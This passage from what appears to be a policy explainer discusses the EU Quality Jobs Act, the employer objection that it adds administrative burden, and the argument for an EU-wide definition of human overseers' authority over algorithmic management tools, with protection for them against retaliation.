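None of these measures helps when the problem is what the system was designed to do. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) found that most algorithmic management tools assist human managers, yet often make work more intense despite oversight. An overseer can correct a warehouse worker's misrecorded score, but management and the union must deal with a target that is too high for everyone.

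### Do new duties contradict simplification?

The Commission wants to cut administrative burdens by 25% for companies in general and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones. BusinessEurope asks it not to undermine that effort by adding burdens through the Quality Jobs Act. The German employers' confederation, BDA, argues in its *Position paper on the European Commission's proposed Quality Jobs Act* (2026) that many EU and national rules already govern AI at work.

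Many rules already exist, but they don't necessarily protect overseers. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, notes that the AI Act places fewer obligations on deployers than on providers. The briefing describes deployers' duties to workers as little more than informing them and ensuring human oversight.

BusinessEurope counts legal uncertainty and inconsistent enforcement among the costs of regulation. An undefined duty to give overseers "authority" creates both, since banks in different countries may have to pay lawyers to assess whether a countersignature is lawful. A clear EU-wide definition would reduce that cost without adding a form or a report.

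The employers' objection is stronger against staffing rules, which are costly, and against 27 different national laws on overseers. It is a good reason to put the definition and the ban on retaliation in Article 26, and to require extra staff only where an error could do serious harm. It doesn't show that oversight fails or that overseers should have less power.
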